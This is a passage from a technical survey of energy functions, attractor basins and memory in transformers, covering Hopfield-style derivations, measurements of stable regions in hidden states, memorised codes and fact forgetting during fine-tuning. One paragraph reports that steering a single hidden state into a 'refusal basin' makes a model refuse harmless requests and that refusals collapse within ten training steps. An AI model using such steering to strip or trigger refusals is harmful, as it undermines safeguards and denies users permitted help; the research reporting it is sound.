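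Finally, the layers have different weights, so even if each had its own energy, a step that lowers the energy of layer 10 could raise that of layer 11. The stack also stops after a fixed number of steps. Hoover, Liang and colleagues point out in *Energy Transformer* (2023) that even a transformer with the same weights at every layer need not converge to a resting state.

### Restoring a true energy

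Hoover and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, choosing an energy first and deriving the block from it. Their attention energy adds a log-sum-exp for every token $C$ in every head:

$$E_{\text{att}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{\text{heads}}\sum_{C}\ln\sum_{B\neq C}\exp(\beta\,k_B^{\top}q_C).$$

Token A appears in this formula twice, once through its own query and once through its key, which other tokens' queries look up. The update for A therefore has two terms. For one head, it is

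$$W_Q^{\top}\sum_{C\neq A}a_{A\to C}\,k_C\;+\;W_K^{\top}\sum_{C\neq A}a_{C\to A}\,q_C,$$

where $a_{A\to C}$ is the share of A's attention that goes to C. The left-hand term is ordinary attention with the values set to $W_Q^{\top}k_C$. The right-hand term is new. If C puts 90% of its attention on A, then A also moves so that its key fits C's query better, with a weight of 0.9. In Hopfield retrieval this term is unnecessary because the keys never move. Here they do, and without it a token could improve its own match while spoiling the match of every token that attends to it.

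The counterpart of the MLP is a Hopfield network with learned patterns $\xi_\mu$ and energy $-\sum_B\sum_\mu G(\xi_\mu^{\top}g_B)$, where $g_B$ is the normalised state of token $B$ and $G$ is the integral of the activation function. Unlike the keys in attention, these patterns are the same for every input. The network's update uses the same matrix for its input and output projections.

To handle normalisation, Hoover and colleagues keep both the raw state $x$ and the normalised state $g$, and move $x$ along minus the gradient with respect to $g$. With $M_A=\partial g_A/\partial x_A$ and a time constant $\tau$, the total energy changes at the rate

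$$\frac{dE}{dt}=-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_A\Big(\frac{\partial E}{\partial g_A}\Big)^{\!\top}M_A\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial g_A}\le 0.$$

The inequality holds because their normalisation is the gradient of a convex function, so $M_A$ cannot make the product negative. This requires all coordinates to share one gain, whereas ordinary layer normalisation learns a separate gain for each, which can break the condition.

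Hoover and colleagues trained the model to complete ImageNet pictures with half of their 16-by-16-pixel patches hidden, using a single block run 12 times. They also applied it to graphs. Every token in this model can influence every other, and every step uses the same weights. The guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to a language model in which tokens can't influence earlier ones and each layer has its own weights.

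### A separate energy for each token

*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) handles the causal mask by defining a separate energy for each token instead of a joint energy. Each energy is a function of a copy of the token's own state, with the states that the head can attend to held fixed. A single gradient step of size one gives multi-head attention exactly, provided each head uses one matrix for both keys and values and another for both queries and outputs.

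They treat the MLP in a similar way. Most current models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two projections of the hidden state before projecting back. The gated MLP becomes a gradient step if the final projection is the transpose of one of the first two and the other is held at its starting value.

Rotary embeddings, which many models use to encode position, cause a further difficulty. They rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so when keys double as values, the value a token supplies would depend on which token attends to it. Xu and colleagues avoided the extra computation this would require by using a simple penalty on distance instead.

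The models had 86 to 162 million parameters and were trained from scratch, with one further comparison at 256 million. Sharing matrices halves the attention parameters and removes a third of those in the MLP. Replacing ordinary attention only slightly raised perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing the MLP raised it more. Taking two gradient steps per layer improved both replacements, and two-step attention could reach lower perplexity than ordinary attention with fewer parameters. Running an ordinary layer twice gave little or no benefit, and taking three or more gradient steps brought no consistent gain.

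These results suggest that small language models don't need most of the freedom that breaks the gradient form, but they aren't evidence that existing models, trained without the constraint, have an approximate energy. Even in the constrained models, the energy changes from layer to layer as the weights and context change. The attention energy also lacks the quadratic term, so on its own it has no minimum where a state could settle. Xu and colleagues tested prediction quality and did not look for basins.

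### Basins without an energy function

A system can have basins even if its updates are not gradient steps. Suppose an update moves $(x,y)$ a tiny step in the direction $(-x-y,\;x-y)$. Its Jacobian isn't symmetric, so it isn't a gradient step, but every starting point still spirals into the origin. The squared distance to the origin falls with each step, so it is an energy in the broad sense of a number that the dynamics only lower. Mathematicians can construct such a function for the basin of any stable resting state, but the construction uses the basin itself. A general network lacks an energy that one can read off the weights and use to find the basins.

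Pham (2026) argues in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* that basins, rather than an energy function, should define associative memory. The on/off network from 1982 shows why this is reasonable. Suppose that in a stored pattern every unit's input has the right sign and a size of at least $\kappa$, and that no weight exceeds $J_{\max}$ in size. Flipping $k$ units changes any input by at most $2kJ_{\max}$. If that is less than $\kappa$, every unit still receives an input of the right sign, so updating all of them once restores the pattern, whether or not the weights are symmetric.

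Pham builds on work by D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues, who found that training each unit to be predictable from the others creates basins even when the weights are asymmetric. To see whether this extends to text, Pham trained language diffusion models with about 24, 135 and 384 million parameters. These models learn to restore sentences in which some tokens have been replaced with random ones. With little training data, they restored training sentences much better than unseen ones. As the data grew, they got worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring unseen ones, until they did about equally well on both. The basin around a particular sentence therefore depends on how much other text the model has learned from.

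Ordinary language models also learn by predicting tokens from other tokens, but they predict each token only from earlier ones and never revise it. So the repeated correction that Pham measured doesn't take place in them, and evidence for their basins has to come from other sources.

### Stable regions in the residual stream

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer and replaced one with each of 50 blends in turn, running from the first state to the second. They measured how far the state after the last layer moved. The models came from the Qwen2 and OLMo families and had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

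Along a path between two dissimilar prompts, such as one ending in "the street was very" and another in "the street was in", the output hardly changed near either end and jumped in between. Between similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed steadily. In untrained networks the output changed at a nearly constant rate, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. A path between two dissimilar prompts seemed to cross only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of MLP gates changed sign along the way. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

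We would expect a flat stretch if nearby states flowed to a common end state, but also if later layers added the same large vectors despite small changes in their input. In the second case, the original difference would remain but become relatively small. So these regions show that the output is insensitive to small changes, but they don't establish that nearby states converge.

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied what groups of layers do to the states themselves. They sent circles of states through Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured how quickly the output moved along each circle. The output moved slowly around a state from natural text and fast at a barrier between two such states.

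Artificial states with the same average statistics had no such barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished natural from artificial pairs with an AUC between 0.938 and 0.996. AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. As artificial states passed through more layers, their length also came to grow more like that of natural states, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction. The compression is relative, in that states near a natural one spread apart less than states elsewhere but need not move closer together.

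In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found that states from refusals and states from compliant answers fell into two separate basins along one direction. Pushing the state at a single token position into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. But Chen and colleagues found that refusals collapsed within ten training steps. The two groups used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it provides no evidence that having a basin of refusal states protects the behaviour from further training.

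The plateaus could also be explained without stored patterns. Researchers commonly assume that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features interfere slightly with one another. A network that computes with such features has to suppress the interference without suppressing the features. If this explanation is right, models should be more sensitive to a change along one feature direction than to a change along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*.

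They rotated early hidden states toward directions such as "wealth" and "gender" and recorded the angle at which the output left its plateau. They summarised the results with an exponent $p$. If two directions are equally sensitive, the state must rotate $2^{1/2-1/p}$ times as far toward an even mixture of them to leave the plateau, measured by the sine of the angle. At $p=2$ this factor is 1, so no direction is special. For directions built from contrasting prompts, $p$ was about 2.3 across six models, including a Gemma model, while random directions gave about 2. At $p=2.3$ the mixture requires only 5% more rotation, by the same measure. The effect is consistent but small. It fits a general noise filter at least as well as a set of wells around individual memories, and a general filter would not show which memories are hard to edit.

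Other recent papers use "basin" or "attractor" more loosely. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) proposes that a model's layers together pull prompts about one concept toward a shared set of states. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) averages the hidden states of uninformative prompts and calls everything within a chosen radius of that average a basin, so the basin's size depends partly on that choice.

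*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) is closer to a test of dynamics. Interventions at layer 20 during a single step of text generation turned 58–67% of correct answers into wrong ones, but corrected at most 29% of wrong ones, against a baseline of 10%. The paper takes this to mean that wrong answers have wide basins and correct ones are fragile. But an answer can usually be wrong in many more ways than it can be right, so some asymmetry is likely even without basins.

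### Memorised codes and where they are stored

The most detailed attempt to link basins with particular memories is by Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*. They taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 36 layers and 2,048-dimensional hidden states, to associate 1,600 invented identifiers with random five-digit codes, which the model can't guess from general knowledge.

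Liang and colleagues applied rank-8 LoRA to the query and key matrices, the value matrices, the MLP matrices, or all of these. They also varied the training prompts. One group of models always saw "Q: What is E000000's code? A:", with only the identifier changing. The other group saw 53 templates, including commands, database entries and questions after an irrelevant sentence, and some of these prompts were also paraphrased.

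They then measured recall, which is how often the model gives the code it learned in training, and context reading, which is how often it copies a code that appears in the prompt. The original model copied the code from the prompt more than 99% of the time.

| LoRA placed on | Recall, 1 template | Context reading, 1 template | Recall, 53 templates | Context reading, 53 templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
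| Query and key | 100% | 99.5% | 12% | 95% |
| Value | 100% | 92% | 53% | 53% |
| MLP | 100% | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| All of these | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

With one template, every placement gave perfect recall on the training question, but recall fell to zero when Liang and colleagues changed the word order or gave only the identifier. With 53 templates, only the models with changes to the MLP recalled the codes reliably across different wordings. The same models lost the ability to read a code from the prompt. None of their training examples had required them to do this, so the loss was a side effect of how they learned the codes.

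The context-reading failures were often partial. After training on one template, the MLP version typically copied the first four digits correctly and got the last one wrong, for example 93819 instead of 93810. When the prompt gave a different code from the memorised one, no model trained on one template produced the memorised code. Models trained on 53 templates produced the memorised first digit about 77% of the time, but their accuracy fell to near chance by the fifth digit, while their confidence stayed the same.

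Liang and colleagues conclude that the MLPs shape the basins, while queries and keys only steer the state among them. Adapter size may explain part of the difference, because LoRA adds far more trainable parameters to the MLP than to attention. At rank 8, it adds about 313,000 per layer to the MLP in this model, 51,000 to the query and key matrices and 18,000 to the value matrices. But size can't be the whole explanation, because training the value matrices gave 53% recall across varied prompts, while training the query and key matrices gave only 12% with nearly three times as many parameters. Finlayson and colleagues also attribute error correction mainly to the MLPs, based on their own observations and earlier work.

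If this is right, the lasting basins come from a different part of the transformer than the one that matches Hopfield retrieval. The separation theorems cover only queries and keys, so they would not apply to a memorised code.

### The Jacobian measurements

Liang and colleagues also looked for signs of an energy function in the model before fine-tuning. They computed Jacobians at seven layers for five prompts and measured the correlation $\varphi$ between each entry $J_{ij}$ and its mirror image $J_{ji}$. The correlation is 1 for a perfect gradient and about 0 for a matrix with no such structure.

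The correlation was about 0 for the query-key path. For the value path, which carries content from the attended tokens to the output, it averaged 0.59 and peaked at 0.72 in layer 15. If the Jacobian's entries average about zero, a correlation of 0.59 means that roughly 80% of its squared size is symmetric, compared with 50% for a random matrix. The symmetric part's squared size was at least 25 times as large in the MLPs as in the other components, which Liang and colleagues take as confirmation that MLPs create most of the basins' depth.

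But a large symmetric part doesn't necessarily pull states together. If the Jacobian of an update is $-0.5$ times the identity matrix, adding the update to the state halves the distance between nearby states. If it is $+0.5$ times the identity, the distance grows by half. Both Jacobians have symmetric parts of the same size, so the measurement shows that MLPs strongly change the distances between states, but not whether those distances shrink or grow.

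The value result also covers only what a token copies from itself, because the calculation holds the attention weights fixed and measures how a token's state affects its own update. The value and output matrices alone have a correlation of about 0.02. The high figure appears when each head is weighted by the token's attention to itself, and in layer 15 one head, with 81% of its attention on the token itself, dominates the sum. Peaks in the middle layers appeared in five model families, but they were lower in larger models. The measurements show an approximately gradient-like component in some heads, which is far from an energy function for the whole network.

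### What the distances measure

Liang and colleagues locate each basin by averaging the final-layer hidden states of a memorised item over several prompt templates. They then measure how far a new query is from the nearest of these averages. In the model trained on 53 templates, memorised identifiers were about 22 away on average, and about 35 away when the question had unfamiliar wording. Identifiers the model had never seen were about 133 away. Across 450 queries of all kinds, distance predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.968 for the uncertainty of the output.

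These distances show that the model gives each memorised identifier a recognisable final state that doesn't depend much on the wording, but not that nearby states move toward it. A lookup table that assigned one fixed vector to each identifier would produce the same pattern without any attraction.

Part of the separation also comes from how the centres are built, since every memorised item has its own centre and no unseen item does. This matters most in a test on facts from pre-training. The original model correctly answered 149 of 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents, and Liang and colleagues built centres only from those 149 answers. Distance then separated correct from incorrect answers perfectly. When they used the capitals' centres to judge the language questions, the AUC fell to 0.17, far worse than guessing.

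Distance does not always track recall. With 1,600 codes and one template, the MLP version recalled every code in the training format, but distance separated known from unknown identifiers with an AUC of only 0.43. Either the model can recall these codes without basins, or the distance fails to detect their basins. The result also depends on the layer. In one additional model, the separation was perfect at layers 29 and 30, but the AUC was only 0.73 at the final layer, which the main analysis uses.

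The evidence for convergence is weak. On a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, 31 of 60 unseen identifiers appeared to move into a memorised basin as the model generated digits. In a separate analysis of 100 unseen identifiers, only nine showed signs of capture, and even those started at a distance of about 120. The paper also switches between the state's motion from layer to layer and its motion from one generated digit to the next, although a basin for one kind of motion need not be a basin for the other.

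A noise test comes closer to measuring width. Liang and colleagues added random noise to the input embeddings of 30 identifiers and checked whether the MLP versions still recalled the codes. When the noise in each coordinate was 0.5% of the embedding's length, the model trained on 53 templates made no errors, while the one trained on a single template failed about 4% of the time. At 1%, the error rates were about 6% and 91%. Because the embedding has 2,048 coordinates, the total noise at these two levels was about 23% and 45% of the embedding's length. Training on varied prompts therefore did produce memories that tolerate larger changes to the input.

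The paper mainly argues that varied prompts create deeper basins, but the same test complicates this. In the appendix, the answer margin (the correct answer's logit minus that of its strongest competitor) is smaller after varied training, at about 17 compared with 21. Liang and colleagues describe these basins as shallower but wider, so a more confident answer evidently does not imply a wider basin.

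The paper also describes its training data inconsistently. It states in one place that the varied training set contained no examples of refusing to answer, and in another that it included 1,000 refusals for unknown identifiers. If the refusals were there, they could have helped the model to separate known from unknown identifiers. Most experiments with memorised codes also use a single model, so it's unclear how far the results extend to others.

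### Energy and truthful answers

One can compute a Hopfield-style energy from an ordinary model's attention scores even if the model doesn't descend it. *Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention*, a small workshop study from 2026, tests whether this energy is lower for true statements. It uses one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and 300 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. For each question, the researchers fed the model a true and a false reference answer and compared the average energy.

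The true answers had lower energy on average, with a paired effect size of $-0.27$ (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences). If the differences follow a bell curve, the true answer has the lower energy in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A simple classifier using 15 features derived from the energy reached an AUC of 0.66. Most of the difference appeared in the early layers, up to layer 8.

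This is weak evidence that energy tracks truth. It is not evidence about basins, because the study compares the energies of two texts without following a state as its energy decreases. A log-sum-exp energy also falls as the number of keys grows, so a difference in answer length could produce part of the effect.

Liang and colleagues give another reason for caution about early layers. In one of their fine-tuned models, an energy computed from the value path separated memorised from unseen identifiers with an AUC of 0.87 at the first layer, where distance did no better than chance. They attribute this to traces that fine-tuning left on the identifiers used in it, rather than to closeness to a memory. By layer 29, where distance separated the two groups perfectly, the energy's AUC had fallen to 0.65.

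### An untested prediction about varied prompts

Liang and colleagues did not test whether the codes survive later training on unrelated text, or try to change individual codes. Their closest experiment trained a small added network to predict whether an answer would be correct, and for four epochs this training also updated the LoRA weights. Distance to the nearest centre then predicted correctness much less well, with its AUC falling from 0.994 to 0.728. But this training used questions about the identifiers themselves, and the AUC does not measure recall.

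Their results do suggest, though, that a memory learned from varied prompts should survive later training better than one learned from a single prompt.

The reasoning is that later training changes the hidden states that reach the layers holding the memory. A small shift in these states affects those layers much as noise in the input does, and the models trained on 53 templates tolerate about twice as much noise. But later training can also change the MLP weights that hold the memory, and then a wide state basin may not help, as in the earlier $\tanh$ example. The smaller answer margin after varied training could even make these memories easier to overwrite.

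A direct test would take fairly little compute. One could train the two MLP versions, which both start with perfect recall on the original question, on the same unrelated text and measure which keeps that recall longer. The comparison would have to match how far the weights move, because otherwise one model might keep its codes by changing less. Adding random noise to the weights of both models would also help separate the effect of a wider state basin from that of a wider weight basin.

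## Facts stored in weights: how overlap predicts what later training overwrites

A language model has to retain a fact such as "Milan is in Italy" from one prompt to the next. Attention's stored patterns last only as long as the prompt, but an outer-product memory keeps its keys and answers in the weights, which later training changes. This leads to the testable prediction that learning a new fact should damage old facts about subjects the model represents similarly and leave the rest mostly unchanged.

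### How many facts a matrix can hold

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied this memory as a model of factual recall. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, and each answer $y$ has the vector $u_y$ that the model's final matrix uses to compute its logit. If $W$ is the sum of outer products given earlier, the logit of $y$ for subject $x$ is

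$$s_y(x)=u_y^{\top}Wk_x.$$

The model gives the answer with the highest logit, so even large distortion from crosstalk is harmless as long as the right answer still comes first. A Hopfield network has to restore nearly every unit of a pattern, which is much harder. Nichani and colleagues proved that, with random vectors, a $d \times d$ matrix can store a number of facts nearly proportional to its $d^2$ parameters. They proved similar results for an MLP and for a one-layer transformer, which can store facts either in its MLP or in the attention matrices that carry values to the output.

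In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the exact limit for large random memories. Some matrix recalls all $n$ facts if $d^2$ is above $2n\ln n$, and no matrix does if $d^2$ is below it. A rough argument shows where the logarithm comes from. The correct answer has a score of about 1, and each wrong answer has a random score of typical size $\sqrt{n}/d$. The largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times the typical size, and recall fails once this largest score reaches 1. For $d=2{,}048$, the formula gives about 174,000 facts, compared with about 280 patterns for a Hopfield network with 2,048 units.

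The plain sum of outer products is less efficient. Barnfield and colleagues proved that it works when $d^2$ is above $8n\ln n$, or up to about 49,000 facts in this example. In the plain sum, the scores of correct answers also fluctuate, so the lowest correct score falls about as far as the highest wrong score rises. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) reaches the same limit of $2n\ln n$ by another route and describes how the best matrix avoids this inefficiency by raising every correct score just above the highest wrong score. A matrix close to its limit therefore has very small answer margins, and a little extra crosstalk is enough to change an answer.

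### What one training step does to an old fact

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used the outer-product memory to explain why SFT on new facts makes a model worse at recalling facts it already knew. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on known facts outside the training set. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly under all 20 sets of prompts. Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points lower with the new facts than without them.

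To see why this might happen, take one SFT step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$, and treat the keys as fixed. Let $p_y$ be the model's current probability for answer $y$. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of $y$ is $p_y-1$ for the correct answer and $p_y$ for every other. Each logit is $u_y^{\top}Wk_{x_j}$, so the gradient with respect to $W$ is the sum of these derivatives times $u_yk_{x_j}^{\top}$. With learning rate $\eta$, the step adds

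$$\Delta W_j=\eta\,(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\,k_{x_j}^{\top},$$

where $\bar u_j=\sum_y p_yu_y$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. This change has rank one, like each term of the original memory. Its effect on the logit of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ is

$$u_y^{\top}\Delta W_jk_{x_h}=\eta\,u_y^{\top}(u_{a_j}-\bar u_j)\;\times\;k_{x_j}^{\top}k_{x_h}.$$

The left-hand factor depends on the answers. The right-hand factor is the key overlap, and it alone determines which old subjects feel the change.

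For example, suppose the new fact is that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece. Assume all the vectors have length 1, the answer vectors are perpendicular, and $\eta=1$. If the model starts with a probability of one third each for Greece, Italy and France, the step raises Bergadena's logit for Greece by 0.67 and lowers the other two by 0.33. If Bergadena's key has an overlap of 0.7 with Milan's, then Milan's logit for Greece rises by 0.47 and its logit for Italy falls by 0.23, so Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by 0.7. With an overlap of 0.1, it would shrink by 0.1.

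Thousands of new facts with different answers push Milan's logits in different directions, so much of the effect cancels. What remains is like a random walk. Kaplan and colleagues show that its variance is at most a constant times $\eta^2S_h/d$, where

$$S_h=\sum_j\big(k_{x_j}^{\top}k_{x_h}\big)^2$$

is the summed squared overlap between the old subject and all the new ones. The division by $d$ comes from the assumption that answer vectors point in random directions, which makes them nearly perpendicular when $d$ is large. The typical size of this interference noise is therefore, up to a constant,

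$$\sigma_h=\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}.$$

Let $m_h$ be the old fact's answer margin before fine-tuning. The chance of forgetting the fact is roughly $g(m_h/\sigma_h)$, where $g$ is some decreasing function. So at a given average overlap, a fact with twice the margin should withstand four times as many new facts.

Some indirect evidence supports the role of the margin. Kaplan and colleagues also tracked facts that the model knew only partially, answering correctly under some prompts but not others. Accuracy on these fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, while accuracy on well-known facts ended about 13 points below its starting level. This fits the law if partial knowledge means a smaller margin, though consistency across prompts is only a stand-in for the margin.

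### Tests with invented places

To vary the overlap directly, Kaplan and colleagues invented places with two kinds of name. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a real country at random and trained the model on 1,000 to 1,000,000 of these facts, with the same question wording throughout.

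The model learned every new fact, whether the facts were about name-like places or random identifiers. With name-like places, accuracy on held-out facts fell by several points even in the smaller runs and by 39 points with a million new facts. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale. The drops were similar when the answers were invented country names or random labels instead of real countries, at 38 to 41 points for a million name-like places and 4 points for a million random identifiers.

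In a further experiment with four degrees of resemblance, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two of the tokens in each name-like place with tokens from random identifiers, and trained on 10,000 new facts of each kind. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1) between the model's last-layer representations of the new names and those of real city names.

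| New subjects | Mean cosine with real cities | Accuracy lost on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The order of forgetting matches the order of overlap, which one could have measured in the original model. The cosines kept this order at every layer after the earliest ones, so the prediction doesn't require knowing exactly where the model stores the facts.

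### Why the rule predicts order but not size

The size of the difference in forgetting is harder to explain. For a fixed number of new facts, the law makes interference noise proportional to overlap, so name-like places should produce $0.71/0.45\approx1.6$ times as much noise as random identifiers, but forgetting differs by a factor of five.

This is not yet a contradiction, because $g$ can be steep. If every old fact has the same margin and the noise follows a bell curve, a 2.1% loss implies a margin about 2.03 times the noise's standard deviation. When the noise is 1.6 times as large, that ratio drops to 1.29 and the loss rises to 9.9%, close to the observed 10.3 points. For the two intermediate kinds of name, the same calculation gives losses of 5.7 and 7.6 points, compared with the observed 3.8 and 7.2.

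But the predictions stop matching the results when the number of facts changes. Going from 10,000 random identifiers to a million multiplies $S_h$ by 100 and the noise by 10. The same bell curve then predicts a loss of about 42%, but the model lost about 4 points. The predicted order is also wrong across scales. The mean cosines imply that a million random identifiers should create about six times as much noise as 10,000 name-like places, yet they caused less than half the forgetting.

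The law could still hold if random identifiers hardly interfere at all and their few points of loss come from something else, such as adapting to the question format. A cosine of 0.45 would then have to count as almost no overlap, which is plausible if a large part of every cosine is common to all subjects. If that common part were 0.40, for instance, the remainders would be 0.05 and 0.31, which differ by a factor of six instead of 1.6. Kaplan and colleagues report no such baseline, so 0.40 is only an illustration, but it shows that the size of the effect is hard to predict from an average cosine alone.

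Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, give a reason to treat the common part separately. In their model, every key mixes a direction that all facts share with a direction specific to each fact. Training writes whatever the new facts have in common along the shared direction, which moves all the old hidden states together. If the new answers come from the same range as the old ones, the updates along the shared direction largely cancel, and only slow, fact-specific damage remains. If the new answers all come from a range that the old facts never use, the updates add up and the new answers outscore the old ones.

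One test of this used a small transformer trained on invented biographies. After fine-tuning on 500 new people whose answers came from a separate range, the model's recall of one set of old facts collapsed, then partly returned although the model never saw those facts again, and finally declined slowly. Subtracting the average change in the old facts' logits removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, removing the largest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So interference through the shared part of the keys can be severe but reversible, while the fact-specific part does lasting damage even when it is small. An average cosine combines the two parts, so it can't distinguish reversible interference from lasting damage.

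In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiments, the old and new places had the same real countries as answers, in roughly equal numbers. The shared part should therefore have done little lasting harm, which would help explain why a cosine of 0.45 did so little damage. It is less clear why random identifiers with random labels for answers also led to a loss of only 4 points, since those labels did form a separate range.

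The derivation also assumes that no two new facts have the same answer and that none has the old fact's answer. In practice, answers repeat constantly, because there are a million facts and a limited number of countries. The derivation further assumes that the keys stay fixed, but Kaplan and colleagues found that training moved the hidden states of held-out subjects at a middle layer. The shift, measured as one minus the cosine between the states before and after, was about 5% after training on random identifiers and about 11% after training on name-like places. The fixed-key assumption is therefore least accurate for name-like places, where forgetting is greatest.

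Even a much more careful linear model can fail to predict forgetting over a whole training run. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) measured how the answer margins of individual facts respond to small weight changes in models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their standard tests, the predicted changes correlated with the actual ones at 0.974 to 0.998. But they also used these measurements to make five preregistered predictions of forgetting, and all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times the size of the largest one on which they had checked the linear model.

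Su and Zhang could still identify some safe facts. They measured how much each fact's response to a weight change varied over a reference training run, and compared this variation with the fact's margin in that run. When the variation was smaller than the margin, the model never forgot the fact, across nearly 45,000 combinations of a fact and a repeated run. Most facts that failed this test survived too, so it identifies less than a third of the facts that the reference run had left intact. The test also applies only to short LoRA runs of 40 or 80 steps with a simple optimiser. Su and Zhang prove their bounds only for the linear model of the margin, so the bounds do not guarantee the absence of forgetting observed in the real models.

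### Protecting old facts

If old and new facts share a memory, one can protect the old ones either by preventing the model from learning the new ones or by controlling what else changes when it learns them. Kaplan and colleagues tried both on the mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts.

| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out old facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
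| MLP matrices only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention matrices only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Weight decay | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention matrices protected the old facts, but the model learned almost no new ones. It still learned the question format, answering 95% of the known training questions correctly. When Kaplan and colleagues trained smaller parts of the MLP, the damage again rose with the number of new facts learned. When they trained only the two MLP matrices that read from the hidden state, the model learned 24% of the new facts and got 88% of the old ones right. When they trained only the matrix that writes back to the hidden state, it learned 9% of the new facts and got 92% of the old ones right.

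These results fit the earlier finding that models store memorised codes mainly in their MLPs. Attention hardly learned any facts here, so the results don't show that it can learn them without forgetting. They also don't rule out attention storing facts, since the small transformer in Palit and colleagues' main experiments had no MLPs, and its value and output matrices carried most of the common shift. Kaplan and colleagues' appendices are inconsistent about whether it is safe to train the whole attention block or only one of its matrices.

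Self-distillation is the more useful remedy because the model still learns. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and froze a copy. They then trained the model on the full mixture with an extra term in the loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy. Accuracy on the known facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15.

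The other penalties in the table act on the weights. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, most heavily penalises changes to the weights that matter most for a sample of old data. A stronger version raised accuracy on old facts to 87%, but the model learned only 44% of the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues use the rank-one update to explain the difference. The size of $\Delta W_j$ depends on the new key and the answers but not on any old key, so limiting its size can't target the changes that affect overlapping facts. The KL term limits changes to the logits, through which interference harms old facts.

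However, the KL term is computed only on the training questions, so it must protect the held-out facts indirectly. Half of the training questions concern known facts, and keeping the model's answers to them steady probably also steadies its answers about subjects with similar keys. A test on 10,000 name-like places supports the emphasis on logits. Applying the term only to the frozen copy's 76 most likely tokens worked nearly as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, with a loss of about 3 points. With 76 random tokens, the loss was about 10 points, the same as without any penalty.

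The benefit carried over to ordinary training data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard SFT and 1.7 points with self-distillation. The model followed instructions about equally well with both methods. The test used only 229 questions, so each one is worth 0.4 points. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) applied a similar penalty to text that the model had generated itself. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write code in Verilog, a language for designing hardware, and the penalty almost entirely prevented losses on tests of science and general knowledge.

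### Capacity, guessing and opposing gradients

A model may also forget because it is nearly full, so new facts have to displace old ones whatever their subjects are called. Marek and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained models with 6 million parameters on mostly English text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty to protect the English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 got worse at English as its Spanish improved.

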